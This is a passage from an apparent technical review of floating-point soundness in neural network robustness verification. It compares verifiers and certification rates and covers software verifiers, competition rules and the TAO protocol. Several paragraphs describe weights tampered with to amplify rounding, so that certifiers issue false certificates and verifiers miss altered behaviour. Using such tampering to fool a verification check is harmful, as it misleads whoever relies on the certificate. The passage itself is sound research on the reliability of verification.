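They tested ten verifier configurations, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, and all ten missed the altered behavior in two of the five networks. In the first network, the behavior changed with the number format. In the second, it depended on an order of addition that none of the eight tested environments used, although other environments could use it. DeepZ's failure on the second network conflicts with the claim that DeepZ covers different orders of addition.

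Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation is practically sound if it follows the deployed network's exact order, precision and rounding rules. But on parallel hardware the order may change from run to run, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. The standard error bound covers every order, so this search is unnecessary, but the bound is looser. Murray builds on this bound to certify dense ReLU networks in a known format.

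The opposing view is that verified margins are usually much larger than rounding errors, and Murray's own experiments on three ordinarily trained image classifiers support it. The certifier that assumes exact arithmetic issued false certificates only for perturbations of at most 0.000002 in Euclidean length. At the usual sizes of 0.14 to 0.3, a search through all the certified test images found no false certificates. The search could have missed some, and this kind of certifier also leaves more slack than a complete verifier.

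The result changed when Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding. The MNIST network lost only 0.07 points of accuracy, and the same certifier still approved 9,549 test images, but the search refuted 24 of these certificates at the usual size. On CIFAR-10 it refuted 370, or 7.9%. The argument from large margins is therefore reasonable for networks that users trained themselves, but it fails if someone else may have tampered with the weights. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish these cases because it does not account for rounding errors.

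### The cost of covering the deployed network

Murray also measured how many certificates remain once a verifier covers single-precision execution. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool certified. Murray's figures come from a mode that also runs each image in double precision, to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

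| Dataset | Murray, exact | Murray, single precision | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |

The drop in certificates within each tool is more informative than the comparison between the tools, because the networks had been trained for Murray's type of certificate and GPUPoly checked smaller regions. Murray subtracts one error term from the output margin. GPUPoly adds an error to every product in its back-substitution, and these errors compound through the layers. The figures favor GPUPoly, since they come from a modified version that leaves out some of the single-precision errors. The original single-precision mode certified almost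 nothing on four of the five datasets. In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates when it accounted for the network's rounding errors.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks in C, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest.

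One of their examples, the activation function x/(|x| + 1), also matters for the monotonicity test. The function always increases in exact arithmetic, but in single precision its value drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003. Evaluating only the two ends of a range can therefore miss the largest computed value by a rounding error, even when the sign of the exact derivative is certain.

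Verification competitions face the same difficulty when they check counterexamples. Earlier editions relaxed the constraints slightly, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted the relaxed version. Ladner and colleagues now require a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly, and they compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses its constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that proved the property.

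*TAO* (2025) addresses the related problem of checking that someone else ran a network correctly. Making every run identical would slow the network down, so TAO accepts results within a tolerance for each operation, based on theoretical error bounds and measured errors. If two parties disagree, the protocol narrows the dispute to one operation and checks only that operation.

Rounding errors are harder to account for in shorter number formats. Manino and colleagues note that some accelerators favor 16-bit or even 8-bit floating point. At 16 bits, neither Murray's certifier nor GPUPoly certified a single image. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks that avoid floating point, and Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit. Some accelerators multiply in 16 bits but add the products in 32, which reduces the error considerably. Murray's certifier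 does not yet cover this case, although numerical analysts have worked out the error bounds for it.
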